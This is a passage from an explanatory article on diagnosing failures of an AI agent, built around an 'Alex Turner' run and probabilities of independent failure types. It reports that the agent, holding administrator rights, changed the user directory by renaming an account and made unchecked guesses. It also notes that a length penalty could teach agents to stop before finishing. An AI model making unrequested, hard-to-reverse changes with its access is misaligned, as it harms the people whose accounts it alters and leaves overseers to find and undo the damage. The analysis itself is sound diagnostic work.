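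For the "Alex Turner" run, an engineer could repeat the task ten times, resetting the company's websites before each run. If the agent usually found the right person, the first row would apply. If it kept changing the user directory, but only on this task, the engineer should suspect the administrator rights or a confusing chat page. If it also made unchecked guesses on unrelated tasks, the engineer should suspect Nova Pro itself.

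Checking that each message goes to the person it addresses is still a sensible first repair, because the check is easy to add and acts on the best-supported link, from the misdirected message to the waiting. It would also help test the two explanations. If the agent then contacted the right person and finished the task, the chain would explain most of the failure. If it found the right person but guessed another address and got stuck, a general weakness would become a more likely explanation.

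Rolling back the agent in this run would not undo the rename. The restored agent would find two people called Alex Turner in the directory and have no record of having renamed one of them. Somebody would have to restore the account separately or tell the agent about the rename.

### When the wrong repair does harm

Under both views, a better model should help, and so should an outside check that uses evidence the agent ignored. Both also give a reason to count every failure type after a repair, including those the repair wasn't meant to fix.

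An engineer who follows the network view risks endlessly patching one failure type after another. In the earlier example, a careless run had a 60% chance of each failure type, independently of the others. With five failure types, 99.0% of careless runs contain at least one failure. Completely blocking one type lowers this only to 97.4%. The engineer would see the blocked failure disappear from the logs and could easily think the repair had worked.

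Suppressing a late symptom is just as misleading when the failures do form a chain. A rule that stopped the "Alex Turner" run after three waiting turns would have removed 78 of the 81 waiting turns, but the agent would still not have asked Alex Turner anything. Such a rule saves money and brings in a human sooner, but it shouldn't count as fixing the earlier failure.

The latent-cause view can lead developers to train a model to correct a fault that lies outside it. When the runs in *T1* grew longer, penalizing length would have seemed a natural way to correct a model that wastes steps. *T1* warns that the penalty would have left the memory failure unresolved. It might even have taught the agents to stop before finishing the work, with the summaries still broken.
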